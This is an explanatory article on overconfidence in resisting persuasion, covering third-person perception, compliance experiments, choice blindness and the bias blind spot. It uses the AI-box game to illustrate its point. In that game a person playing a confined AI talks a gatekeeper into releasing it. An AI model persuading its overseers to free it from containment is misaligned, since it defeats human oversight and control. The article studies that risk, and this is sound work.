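# Overconfidence in Resisting Persuasion and in Beating a Stronger Opponent

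## What the two errors are and how they can be measured

Overconfidence in resisting persuasion is the belief that arguments, advertising or pressure influence oneself less than they really do. It is a form of *illusion of invulnerability*, the belief that one is safer from a harm or an influence than one really is. Since 1983, communication researchers have studied a related belief, *third-person perception*, that a message influences other people more than oneself. A different mistake is wrongly expecting to resist someone who argues better than oneself. Both mistakes matter when a person must judge or approve the work of a more persuasive party, such as a human adviser or an AI system.

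A game from July 2002 shows how easily the two errors overlap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, played an AI confined to a computer, communicating by text. The other player, the *gatekeeper*, had to talk with him for at least two hours without letting him out. Yudkowsky recounts in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that this gatekeeper knew an earlier one had given in, but was still convinced that "there is nothing you could say to convince me to let you out". Yudkowsky asked whether a superhuman AI could do it. The gatekeeper could not imagine anything that even such an AI might say to get out. They bet 20 dollars, and Yudkowsky won.

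The gatekeeper had made two claims. "I am hard to influence" is about how a person responds to many messages from many speakers, while "I will beat this opponent" is about one particular pairing. Suppose a gatekeeper would hold out against 95 of every 100 persuaders, while most people would hold out against 60. That gatekeeper is hard to influence, but still loses if the persuader in the chat is one of the other five. Similarly, an easily influenced person may beat a clumsy opponent. Years of ignoring salesmen are decent evidence that someone is hard to influence, but rather weak evidence about how they will do in any particular contest.

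Yudkowsky replies that being unable to imagine a winning argument means only that a mental search has not yet found one. His reply removes a reason for confidence, but it does not prove that a winning argument exists.

### Overestimation, overplacement, overprecision

Psychologists long used "overconfidence" for several errors, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated into three. *Overestimation* is thinking one's performance or chance of success is better than it is. A student overestimates if she believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. *Overplacement* is thinking one ranks higher among others than one does. The same student overplaces herself if she thinks she is the best in a class where half the students beat her. *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that is 90 percent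 certain to contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. *Calibration* is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated person who says "90 percent" on a hundred occasions is right on about ninety of them.

The claim "I am hard to influence" can be overconfident in any of these ways, depending on what the speaker means. "This leaflet will barely shift my opinion" may be overestimation, and "I am harder to influence than most people" may be overplacement. "No argument could ever move me" expresses a certainty that may be overprecise even if the speaker is quite resistant.

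"I will beat this opponent" is a forecast of success, so the usual risk is overestimation, though the speaker is also ranking their own resistance above the opponent's skill. A single defeat is weak evidence against a gatekeeper's claim to have a 90 percent chance of winning, since a gatekeeper with that chance would still lose one game in ten on average, but it does refute a claim that losing was impossible.

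For overplacement Moore and Healy use a formula that gives credit for real superiority:

overplacement = (E[Xᵢ] − E[Xⱼ]) − (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The first bracket is the lead a person expects to have over someone else, and the second is the actual lead. Suppose a woman expects to resist nine out of ten sales pitches and expects another customer to resist five, but she resists seven and the other customer resists six. She expects a lead of four but has a lead of one, so she overplaces herself by three. She also overestimates her own resistance by two. If her actual lead were four, her overplacement would be zero.

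In Moore and Healy's experiment, the "somebody else" was a randomly chosen earlier participant. A gatekeeper's opponent is not chosen at random, and persuading and resisting can't be scored on the same scale. The workable measure for such a contest compares people's stated chance of holding out with how often people who state that chance hold out.

The two errors do not always occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores while believing that they did worse than others, so evidence of one error is not evidence of the other. The most common type of question also fails to separate overestimation from overprecision. For example, a researcher asks a person whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how sure they are. If the person is too sure, the answer counts as both overestimation and overprecision. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74 percent of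 studies of overestimation used this method. Asking people whether they will resist persuasion, and how sure they are, has the same problem.

Their experiment avoided this problem by asking 82 students to spread their probability over all eleven possible scores on a ten-question quiz, with a payment rule that rewarded honest guesses. Comparing the average of each student's spread with the actual score shows over- or underestimation, and the width of the spread shows how precise the student claims that estimate is. A study of persuasion could use the same method by asking people how many of ten messages will change their minds.

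Frank, Wacker and Ranft (2024), in *Same or Not the Same?*, measured all three forms among 2,867 employees of a pharmaceutical company. The employees took a 20-question quiz on information security, predicted their own scores, rated their confidence in the prediction and guessed their rank among colleagues. About 52 percent overestimated their scores, expecting around 15 correct answers on average but giving fewer than 12. Nearly 48 percent overplaced themselves, and only 24 percent counted as overprecise. How common overconfidence appeared therefore depended on which form was measured.

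### Changing one's mind, giving in, being fooled

An employee may score well on the security quiz, which measures knowledge, and still read out a password to a confident caller. This is possible because "influence" covers several different outcomes. *Attitude change* is a shift in what a person thinks or favours. *Compliance* is doing what somebody asks, whether or not one's opinion has changed. *Deception* succeeds when one party misleads another into believing something false.

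Attitude change, compliance and deception don't always occur together. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky complied, but may still have thought that releasing a real AI would be a disaster. A clerk who pays a forged invoice is deceived and complies with a request, but has no opinion at stake. A voter who reads accurate figures and switches sides has changed her attitude without being deceived.

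Resistance to one outcome need not carry over to another, because the defences differ. Firm convictions may keep a person from changing their political views, but they offer little help against a fraudulent invoice, where the useful defence is checking the account number. So someone who correctly notices that they rarely change their mind about politics has learned little about how well they would resist a fraudster.

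The subject matter and the role of the persuader may also make a difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued about questions of fact and reasoning. Because these questions have correct answers, the researchers could distinguish people who were misled from people who merely changed their opinion. The models succeeded much more often than in similar experiments elsewhere. Part of the gap came from the choice of questions. In two of the experiments, the final question was the one each participant felt least sure about, and less confident people were easier to persuade throughout. The researchers also suspect that people relied on the model because it appeared as a neutral adviser rather than a debater, and that they had little emotional stake in the answers. If so, how well someone has resisted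 open opponents on topics they care about is a poor guide to how well they will resist a helpful-sounding adviser on a topic they don't care about.

### Why a gap between self and others does not show who is wrong

Most studies of third-person perception ask people how much a message moves them and how much it moves others, then subtract the first answer from the second. Suppose Anna reads an editorial and reports that it moved her 2 points on an opinion scale and moved other readers 6. The gap is 4 points, but several quite different situations would produce it.

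| What really happened | Anna's error about herself | Anna's error about others | Gap in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moved 6 points | 4 too low | none | 4 |
| Everyone moved 2 points | none | 4 too high | 4 |
| Everyone moved 4 points | 2 too low | 2 too high | 4 |
| Anna moved 2, others moved 6 | none | none | 4 |

If everyone moved 6 points, Anna has an illusion of invulnerability, but if everyone moved 2, she is right about herself and overestimates how easily other readers are persuaded. Douglas and Sutton (2004) explain in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?* why this difference matters in practice. People who underestimate their own susceptibility may expose themselves carelessly to harmful material, and they need to correct their view of themselves. People who overestimate the susceptibility of others may call for unnecessary censorship.

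In the last row, Anna has made no mistake. *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* proposes that a gap based on reasonably accurate information about oneself and others should not count as third-person perception. Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, calls this "earned confidence". To separate it from bias, Lyons used behavioural data and three national surveys with 10,004 respondents.

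Averaging over a whole group rules out the last row if the "others" are the members of that same group, because a class cannot on average have moved less than its own members did. If students report an average movement of 2 for themselves and 6 for their classmates, at least one of these averages is wrong, but the survey doesn't show which. Many studies cannot establish even that there is an error, because they ask about a vague group, such as "other university students", whose actual movement nobody has measured.

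Subtraction also loses information, since reports of 0 and 4 give the same gap as reports of 5 and 9. Researchers have often found that people with larger gaps are more willing to support restrictions on the media. The editor's introduction to *Another Point of View* (2023), a set of essays by scholars of the subject, points out that the belief about others might explain that result by itself.

Counts of people who say they are "above average" have a milder form of the same problem. Lyons, Montgomery and colleagues (2021), in *Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility*, asked Americans how good they were at telling real headlines from false ones. About 90 percent said they were above average, according to the University of Utah. Most people can be above the mean if a few very low scores pull it down, but no more than half can be above the median. So the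 90 percent figure suggests that many of them were mistaken but doesn't show which ones. The researchers also scored how well each person judged actual headlines, which let them measure each person's error. Respondents placed themselves 22 percentiles too high on average, and about one in five was off by 50 percentiles or more.

### What a proper test needs

Testing either claim therefore requires a forecast or self-report from the person, a measured outcome to check it against, and a comparison group that did not meet the persuader.

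A forecast tests whether people know what will happen to them, and a self-report given afterwards tests whether they noticed it. The wording of the question can make either measure inaccurate. In 2017 a pollster asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29 percent said "more likely". In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) say they think these voters largely meant that they supported him anyway. Their experiments support this, since people exaggerated their change much less when they could first state their position.

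Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present opinion and then for the opinion they would have held without the information. This version did better when checked against randomised experiments. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects four slips but does not change that conclusion. People still sometimes misjudged what they would otherwise have thought. Their answers are best read as a record of what they believe influenced them, and a test of overconfidence has to compare that belief with the truth.

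General self-ratings cannot replace a measured outcome. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) studied a training exercise meant to protect people from persuasive AI and found that neither participants' ratings of their own AI literacy nor their trust in AI predicted how much the AI persuaded them.

The outcome and the self-report should also share a scale. Earlier studies had measured real change with one question and perceived change with another, so a two-point change on one might not have equaled a two-point change on the other. Their results conflicted on whether people misjudged themselves or others. Douglas and Sutton used the same items throughout. Students in one class rated their own views on gun control and guessed their classmates'. A week later they read a pro-gun text, gave both ratings again, and recalled both earlier ones. Present view minus original view gives the real change,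 and present view minus recalled view gives the change the student perceives. The students underestimated how much their own views had changed.

That first study had no comparison group, and opinions can shift in a week for other reasons. In two further studies, Douglas and Sutton randomly assigned some participants to read nothing. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) shows why a comparison group matters. In that study, a chatbot argued against each participant's initial position, except for participants near the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, so some of the movement would have looked like persuasion even if the chatbot had no effect. Comparing people who had read a warning with people who had not removes this problem, because the drift affects both groups.

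A comparison group reveals only the average effect of a message. Graham and Coppock write the effect on person *i* as Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), the person's opinion with the message minus their opinion without it. Nobody can observe both opinions for the same person at the same moment, so it is much easier to show that a group underestimates how much a message changed its opinions than to show that Anna does.

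For the claim about beating an opponent, the outcome is whether the person holds out. The comparison group would be gatekeepers who spend two hours with a partner but face no attempt at persuasion, since a few might open the box out of boredom or curiosity. Testing for overplacement would also require other people to face the same opponent. Yudkowsky's games had neither comparison group. He played five games against volunteers and won three, and both sides agreed to keep the conversations secret. By his own account, the last three gatekeepers, who played for larger sums and two of whom beat him, did not seem sincerely convinced that no AI could move them. The games show that a person can feel certain of holding out and then give in, but there were far too few to estimate how often this happens.

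## Do people underestimate how much they are influenced?

Communication researchers have far more data than Yudkowsky's five games provide. They have asked thousands of people how much messages influence them and how much the same messages influence others. Few researchers compared the answers with the messages' actual effects, but those who did found, more often than not, that people underestimate the influence on themselves. They agree less about whether people also misjudge the influence on others.

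### A gap that depends on the message

In 1983 Phillips Davison proposed that people who meet a persuasive message expect it to affect others more than themselves, and that they may act on the effect they expect it to have on others. Monck reproduces this hypothesis in *The Third Person Effect*. For example, a woman who hears a false rumour of a sugar shortage may not believe it, but she may still stock up because she thinks her neighbours will. Davison called the whole sequence the third-person effect. Third-person perception is the first part, the expectation that others will be more affected. He generally described this perception as an overestimate of the effect on others, though Monck also quotes him asking whether people might instead underestimate the effect on themselves.

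Strong evidence shows that people report being less influenced by messages than others are. A meta-analysis combined 121 effect sizes from 32 published and unpublished studies. The average difference between perceived effects on self and on others was r = .50, which is large by the standards of psychology. Of eight conditions that might change the size of this gap, only the sampling method, the type of participant, and the type of message mattered. College students showed a larger gap than other people. They may think of themselves as smarter than others, or researchers may have made the phenomenon look bigger than it is by studying students so often.

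The evidence for the second half of Davison's hypothesis, that the gap affects behaviour, is much weaker. In *Another Point of View*, Lyons and Sun note that the correlations between the gap and people's behaviour are only .11 to .15, and that evidence of causation is lacking. For example, someone keenly interested in politics might be both harder to sway and more inclined to argue against misleading news, without either causing the other.

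Sun, Pan and Shen (2008) later assembled 372 effect sizes and found that the gap between perceived influence on others and on oneself depends heavily on whether people think it desirable to be influenced. They measured the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. It was .86 for undesirable messages and .65 for ambiguous ones. For desirable messages it was −.17, meaning that people saw slightly more influence on themselves, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

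Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*, suspected that the desirable messages in this collection were too varied to show a clear result. For example, a listener may agree with a rap song that condemns violence but report little influence because she dislikes rap. They therefore kept only the studies of advertisements, which have one obvious purpose. For undesirable advertisements, the gap was .83 in the usual direction, with people thinking that others were influenced more than they were. For desirable ones, mainly appeals for social causes, the gap reversed to −.47 (from only seven effect sizes), so people thought they were influenced more than others were. In a second collection, of public service announcements, the reversal was smaller (−.16, from 33 effect sizes), and it appeared only after the researchers excluded studies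 they considered unsuitable.

If people do think that advertisements influence them less than others but charity appeals influence them more, a low opinion of other people's judgement cannot alone explain the difference. Someone who thought others were easily led would expect them to respond more to both a perfume advertisement and a charity appeal. People seem partly to be describing themselves as they would like to be, resistant to salesmen and open to good causes.

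Such an answer can be right. Moser and colleagues mention an advertisement advising drivers who have been drinking to let a companion drive. A person who never drinks is probably right to report no influence from it. Neither meta-analysis compared people's ratings with the actual effects of the messages.

### Remembered and actual changes of opinion

In Douglas and Sutton's first study, 65 psychology students in New Zealand read a text against gun control, and their views moved an average of 0.45 points towards it on a seven-point scale. But when they recalled their earlier views, their answers implied a change of only 0.07 points. They thought their classmates had moved by 0.33 points. The classmates were the same group of students, so the correct figure was also 0.45.

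The two later studies had comparison groups and used messages about fossil fuels. One used a text that called the link between fossil fuels and global warming a myth. The other presented the opposite argument to students' friends and relatives.

| Message | Change people saw in themselves | Change they saw in others | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
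| In favour of fossil fuels | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

In all three studies, people noticed only part of their own change, from about a sixth of it in the first study to about three fifths in the last. They estimated other people's change more accurately.

Douglas and Sutton had expected people to exaggerate how much the message against fossil fuels influenced them, since being moved by a respectable message would be nothing to be ashamed of. People did admit to more change, but they still underestimated it. Vanity alone would not produce this result. A simpler explanation is that people reconstruct their old opinion from their new one and so have little change to report. Douglas and Sutton cite earlier experiments in which people also underestimated how far their attitudes had moved. The result is inconclusive, however, because nobody checked whether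 participants regarded the message as desirable, and many already held views near the top of the scale.

The statistics are also less solid than three matching results suggest. Take the second study, and let C be the readers' current view, R the view they remember having, and N the view of the students who read nothing. The message moved readers by C − N, but they saw a change of C − R. Their error is therefore

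(C − N) − (C − R) = R − N

which is simply the difference between what readers remember thinking and what non-readers think. When Douglas and Sutton compared those two groups directly, the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = .07 on a one-sided test). They also report a much stronger result for the same error, with p below .005, but that test seems to treat the non-readers' average as exact, although it comes from fewer than 50 students. The first study doesn't have this problem because it followed the same people over time, but it had no comparison group. Taken together, the three studies make it likely that people underestimated their own change, without showing precisely by how much.

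The claim that people were right about others is less certain, because it rests on failing to find an error. In the gun study, students underestimated the change in their classmates' views by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant. But the reported test is imprecise enough that the true shortfall could have been about half a point, more than the 0.38 by which students misjudged the change in their own views. Even if people were roughly right about how much others' views had changed, in all three studies they believed those views were less desirable than they actually were.

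Douglas and Sutton also asked the traditional question of how much the message would influence oneself and others. If this question measures perceived attitude change, people who report a large gap between themselves and others should also show a large gap when researchers calculate it from their present and remembered views. The correlation between the two measures was .40 in the second study but close to zero in the other two. Douglas and Sutton suggest that vague wording and a loosely defined group of "others" may explain the near-zero correlations. Even so, the hundreds of results in the meta-analyses may be poor evidence of how much change people would report if researchers asked about their opinions before and after the message.

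Other researchers have reached different conclusions. In an earlier study of a newspaper article critical of a police chief, Albert Gunther found that people judged the article's effect on themselves more accurately than its effect on others, though he measured real and perceived change with different questions. In an essay in *Another Point of View*, Patrick Meirick describes a 2018 study by Chung and colleagues, who combined an experiment on opinion polls with a survey that questioned the same people twice. The researchers found both errors at once. Whether people had moved towards the poll results or against them, they thought others had moved further in the same direction, when in fact they themselves had moved further.

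Part of that result is unavoidable, because people selected for having moved in one direction will have moved further that way than the average person. But the selection does not explain why the two groups held opposite beliefs about everyone else. Meirick thinks they were projecting their own reactions onto others. If so, people's estimates for others may contain some information about themselves that they can't or won't report directly.

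### Forecasting one's own compliance

*The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) found that people are also very bad at predicting whether they would hand a stranger their unlocked phone. That ought to be easier than remembering a subtle shift in opinion, as a student who has changed her mind about guns has to do.

In the first experiment, an experimenter asked 103 university students to unlock their phones and hand them over so the experimenter could take the phones out of the room "to check for some things". One hundred students agreed, 56 of them without any hesitation. Another 100 students, randomly assigned to be forecasters, only imagined the request. Of these, 14 percent said a reasonable person would hand over the phone, and 28 percent said they would do so themselves.

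American judges use the reasonable-person question to decide whether someone freely consented to a police search. It is a poor measure of what people expect others to do, because "reasonable" invites an answer about what people should do. Asking people what they would do themselves is the better test of whether they overestimate their resistance. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine the request or receive it, so the two groups should have been equally willing to comply, but the forecasts of compliance were too low by almost 70 percentage points.

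Other experiments show the same pattern. In one cited by Sommers and Bohns, 68 percent of people predicted that they would refuse to answer at least one of a job interviewer's sexually harassing questions. When researchers staged such interviews, nobody refused. In another, half the respondents predicted that they would confront someone who made a homophobic insult, but nobody did.

Some participants may have judged the request sensibly, so the high compliance is not in itself evidence of gullibility. Briefly lending a phone to a student who is running an experiment is not very dangerous, and refusing is awkward because it implies distrust. The forecasters' mistake was to overlook most of the pressure of having a person stand there waiting. They expected to rate their freedom to refuse at 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but those who received the request rated it at 3.3.

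Douglas and Sutton's participants were roughly right about others, but people who forecast compliance underestimate it in others as well as in themselves. Sommers and Bohns showed this with records from the Los Angeles police, who asked 16,228 motorists for permission to search their cars during six months of 2006. All but three agreed. The researchers told 99 people online how many requests the police had made and offered a dollar to anyone who guessed the number of agreements to within three. The average guess came to 65 percent of the requests, and only eight people won the dollar. People also didn't consistently think themselves firmer than others. In the first phone experiment, forecasters thought themselves more likely to comply than a reasonable person, but in the second they thought themselves less likely.

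The second experiment tested whether fewer people would comply if the experimenter told them that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Of the participants who were told this, 81 percent understood that they could refuse without penalty, compared with 30 percent of those who were not. But 83 percent of the informed group still complied, compared with 90 percent of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The informed group did not feel significantly freer to refuse either. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment can't rule out a real reduction in compliance of up to about 20 percentage points, but even then most people would hand over their phones.

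Unexpectedly, the advice made forecasters somewhat more likely to say they would hand over their phones, raising the share from 12 to 30 percent. It had little effect on real compliance. A study of highway stops in Ohio also found that consent to searches did not fall after police had to tell motorists they were free to go. However, that warning did not mention the right to refuse a search, and some drivers said afterwards that they had not believed it.

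Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, tried to eliminate the effect by asking to read participants' web search histories, where many people have something to hide. Of the people asked to predict their response, 27 percent said they would allow it, but 92 percent of those who received the request did. The gap also appeared when the researchers asked to search bags, and in a more representative sample of people.

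In the follow-up, participants also estimated what share of people would comply. Greco (2024) reports in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* that forecasters guessed 44 percent on average, while the true figure was about 95 percent. People who had just faced the request themselves guessed only 67 percent. In the experiment that offered a bonus for accurately guessing the compliance rate, the bonus did not close the gap, so carelessness does not explain the error about others. Because the bonus did not cover forecasts of their own behaviour, some forecasters may have said they would act more bravely than they privately expected to.

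### The case that other people are not gullible

The opposite view is that people judge their own resistance to persuasion fairly accurately but underestimate other people's. In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, which Freethink discusses in *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from evolutionary psychology that people are much more sceptical than their reputation suggests. A listener who believed everything would be easy to exploit by lying, so natural selection should have favoured people who weigh what they hear against what they already know and how far they trust the speaker.

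Considerable evidence supports Mercier. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled experiments in which people judged whether news items were true. Participants could tell true news from false, and they more often erred by disbelieving true news than by believing false news. They were especially sceptical of news that conflicted with their politics. Pfänder and Altay conclude that helping people accept true news would do more good than making them more sceptical of false news. If most people already believe too little, a voter who assumes that her neighbours will believe any headline is wrong.

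The way people reason about others could easily produce that mistake. In *Behind the third-person effect*, McLeod, Detenber and Eveland found that people judge effects on others by a simple rule: the more someone sees of a message, the more it affects them. For themselves, they use a more complicated rule, in which the effect also depends on other conditions. The simple rule leaves out conditions that also shape other people's reactions, such as whether they skim the message, disagree with it, or look up who is speaking.

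*People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) links this mistake to fear of misinformation. Altay and Acerbi ran two surveys of 300 people each in Britain and repeated them in the United States. The best predictor of how dangerous people considered misinformation was their belief that others were more vulnerable to it than they were. The belief that society's problems have simple causes and solutions was a weaker predictor, and negative attitudes to new technology predicted fear in only some of the surveys. People who worried more also said they were more willing to like and share alarming stories about misinformation. Warnings that the public is gullible may therefore spread mainly among people who think the warnings don't apply to them. PsyPost's *Misinformation alarmism taps into the tendency to view other people as gullible*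 (2023) notes that people may not actually share the stories they say they would, and that the surveys did not measure political affiliation, which may also affect how dangerous misinformation seems.

This is a strong case against treating the public as helpless, but a much weaker one for trusting one's own resistance. Altay and Acerbi measured beliefs about vulnerability, so their surveys can show what correlates with fear of misinformation, but not whether the people who fear it are wrong about others or about themselves. Pfänder and Altay's evidence does concern ability, but only the ability to judge whether news items are true. A reader may correctly reject a false headline and still fail to notice that a month of accurate but one-sided articles has changed her opinion. People can also be sceptical on average and still overestimate how sceptical they are.

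Studies that compare people's self-assessments with their performance have mixed results. PsyPost's *News finds me study identifies a widespread phenomenon linked to fake news* describes one in which many participants thought they were better than others at recognising fake news. Nearly 40 percent of these participants were worse than average, so many were overconfident, but around 60 percent were average or better. This kind of confidence seems to be a weak sign of ability, too weak to rely on.

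The meta-analyses and Altay and Acerbi's surveys can't show which of the two readings is right, because they didn't measure how messages affected people. Douglas and Sutton measured attitude change, as did Chung and colleagues. Both found that people underestimated how much their own attitudes changed, but they disagreed about whether people overestimated the change in others. Sommers and Bohns found clearer results for compliance, with people badly underestimating how willing both they and others were to go along with a request.

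The evidence that people misjudge their own susceptibility to influence is therefore stronger than the evidence that they misjudge other people's, and the direction of their error about others seems to depend on the kind of influence. People probably overestimate how readily others believe false news but underestimate how readily others give in to a face-to-face request. So a person could accept all of Mercier's argument and still be far too confident of refusing an intrusive request.

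### Perceived influence of AI-written messages

Recent work extends the question to messages written by AI systems. In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) ran a two-stage online experiment in which people read health messages written by AI systems or by humans, and later received one of three kinds of training. They give the example of a message that claims daily lemon water prevents 90 percent of cancers and cites Harvard reports that do not exist. The message lacks the usual signs of a hoax because its prose is fluent and its references look respectable.

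People who knew more about AI saw a larger gap between its influence on others and its influence on themselves. So did people who scored higher on critical thinking and those who were more confident that they could check health claims, as Chen and Chiu had predicted. Someone who knows that language models invent references may think that she will spot them but others won't. People who found the task more mentally demanding saw a smaller gap. Chen and Chiu had reasoned that struggling to judge a message reminds people that it could fool them too. People who felt more fear, anxiety or confusion saw a larger gap, while those who felt more hope saw a smaller one.

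People who know more about AI may really be harder to fool, so at least part of their larger gap may reflect a real difference rather than overconfidence. The effect of training is also hard to interpret, because it narrowed the gap while making people better at detecting false messages. The gap is a difference between two ratings, so it doesn't show whether participants became more modest about themselves or more generous about others. The most effective training showed people in advance how messages play on their emotions.

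There is some reason to doubt that people who know a lot about AI deserve their confidence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people's ratings of their own AI literacy did not predict how much an AI persuaded them. But that study concerned persuasion, and people who are good at spotting an invented reference may be no better than others at resisting a well-made argument. A direct test would apply Douglas and Sutton's method to AI-written health messages. If people who know a lot about AI changed their views as much as everyone else but remembered changing them less, their knowledge would have made them more confident but no harder to persuade.

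## Why people do not notice that they have been influenced

Douglas and Sutton's students changed their views on gun control and then remembered having held much the same views all along. Such mistakes tend to begin when something affects a person's judgement without the person feeling influenced. The person later looks inward for an explanation, finds some good reasons, and concludes that those reasons produced the judgement. Psychologists have studied these steps separately, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

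### How the wrong reasons get the credit

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and many looked worried by the question.

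Something similar can happen when people argue about politics. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, joined each group and argued for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it, and those who had opposed it became much more moderate.

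The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned them that they would check. A control group remembered accurately, but the former supporters of busing remembered, on average, having opposed it. No student said the discussion had changed their position, and some thought it had further supported what they already believed. Students who think they have always opposed busing have no reason to ask what changed their minds.

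People can also remember a message and still not notice its effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They gave other reasons, such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

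When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. To find out whether these students had really noticed something, Nisbett and Wilson calculated, for each of eight target words,

awareness ratio = (students who reported an influence) ÷ (students whom the pairs influenced)

They estimated the ratio's denominator, the number of students the word pair had influenced, by taking the number who gave the word after seeing the pair and subtracting the number who gave it without seeing the pair. If students were noticing the influence, the ratio should have been close to 100 percent. It ranged from 0 to 244 percent, so for some words no students reported an influence, and for others far more reported one than had probably experienced it.

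Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people asked what caused a judgement infer a plausible cause and mistake this inference for observation. Liking the box seems a plausible reason to think of Tide, while having memorised "ocean" and "moon" does not. The same habit leads people to report influences that never happened. In another study, students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Vanity can't explain this mistake, because being moved by the description isn't flattering.

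If people only guess at what influenced them, an outsider should be able to guess equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job applicant's file and judge her on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each fact had affected each judgement. Their answers correlated .94 with the real effects for the applicant's intelligence, but only −.31 for how much they liked her, .14 for how sympathetic she seemed, and .11 for how flexible. Other women, who saw only a one-line summary of each fact, guessed the effects no better or worse. Each correlation seems to rest on only five facts, so the exact figures mean little, but having made the judgements gave the readers no visible advantage.

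People are likely to overlook the influence of a speaker's warm manner or a free lunch, even when it changed their minds, because neither is a respectable reason for changing one's mind. They will more readily credit a good argument.

This evidence has some weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Shoppers may also have been right that something else mattered more to them. A later experiment is harder to explain away. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph,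 then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they usually explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

The earrings can't have caused his choice, so he must have thought of that reason afterwards. The researchers call this *choice blindness*. The experiment shows that a reason can feel like the cause of a choice when it could not have been. However, a preference between two strangers' faces is weak, and people may know much more about why they chose their job or their spouse.

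### Why bias is easier to see in other people

The outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study made the same mistakes as the readers because neither group could think of the right causes. Other influences are better known, such as that voters follow their party and that students who fail a test complain about the test. Outsiders suspect bias in these cases, but the person concerned often doesn't. This is the *bias blind spot*, the tendency to see bias in other people's judgement more readily than in one's own.

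In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, who rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on a nine-point scale and the average American's at 6.75. Students in another class rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap. There was no such gap for procrastination, fear of public speaking, or underestimating how long a task will take. These failings are also embarrassing, but people can hardly avoid noticing them.

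In another of their studies, students assessed their own ratings just after showing a probable bias. Of 91 students, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student on traits such as dependability and selfishness. These 79 then read that 70 to 80 percent of people rate themselves above average, and said how an objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 24 percent thought it would be less flattering, while 63 percent said their ratings were accurate and 13 percent said they had been too modest. Some of these students may well have been right, but it is very unlikely that so many were.

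Emily Pronin attributes the blind spot to the *introspection illusion*, her term for giving too much weight to what one finds by looking inward. People judge themselves by their thoughts and motives, and others by their behaviour. Since most biases work without conscious thought, someone who looks inward for a bias finds nothing and takes this as proof that there is none.

Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, tested this on conformity. They showed 44 Princeton students 18 proposals about university policy, each with a note on whether a panel of fellow students supported it. The researchers chose the panel's positions at random. The students voted, looked at their votes beside the panel's, and rated how much the panel had influenced them. Then they did the same for "another participant", whose record was really their own with the agreements moved to different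 proposals.

The students agreed with the panel on 10.55 proposals on average, when chance would have produced 9. To see how much influence this implies, suppose that students simply followed the panel on a share *f* of the proposals and agreed with it half the time on the rest. Then

18 × [*f* + (1 − *f*)/2] = 10.55

which gives *f* ≈ 0.17, or about one vote in six. On a seven-point scale, they rated the panel's influence at 3.07 on themselves and 3.61 on the other participant. Nobody can say whether 3.07 is too low a score for one vote in six. But the two records contained equally many agreements, so the students were applying a different standard to themselves. They said that they had relied far more on their thoughts than on their votes when judging themselves, and on both equally when judging the other person.

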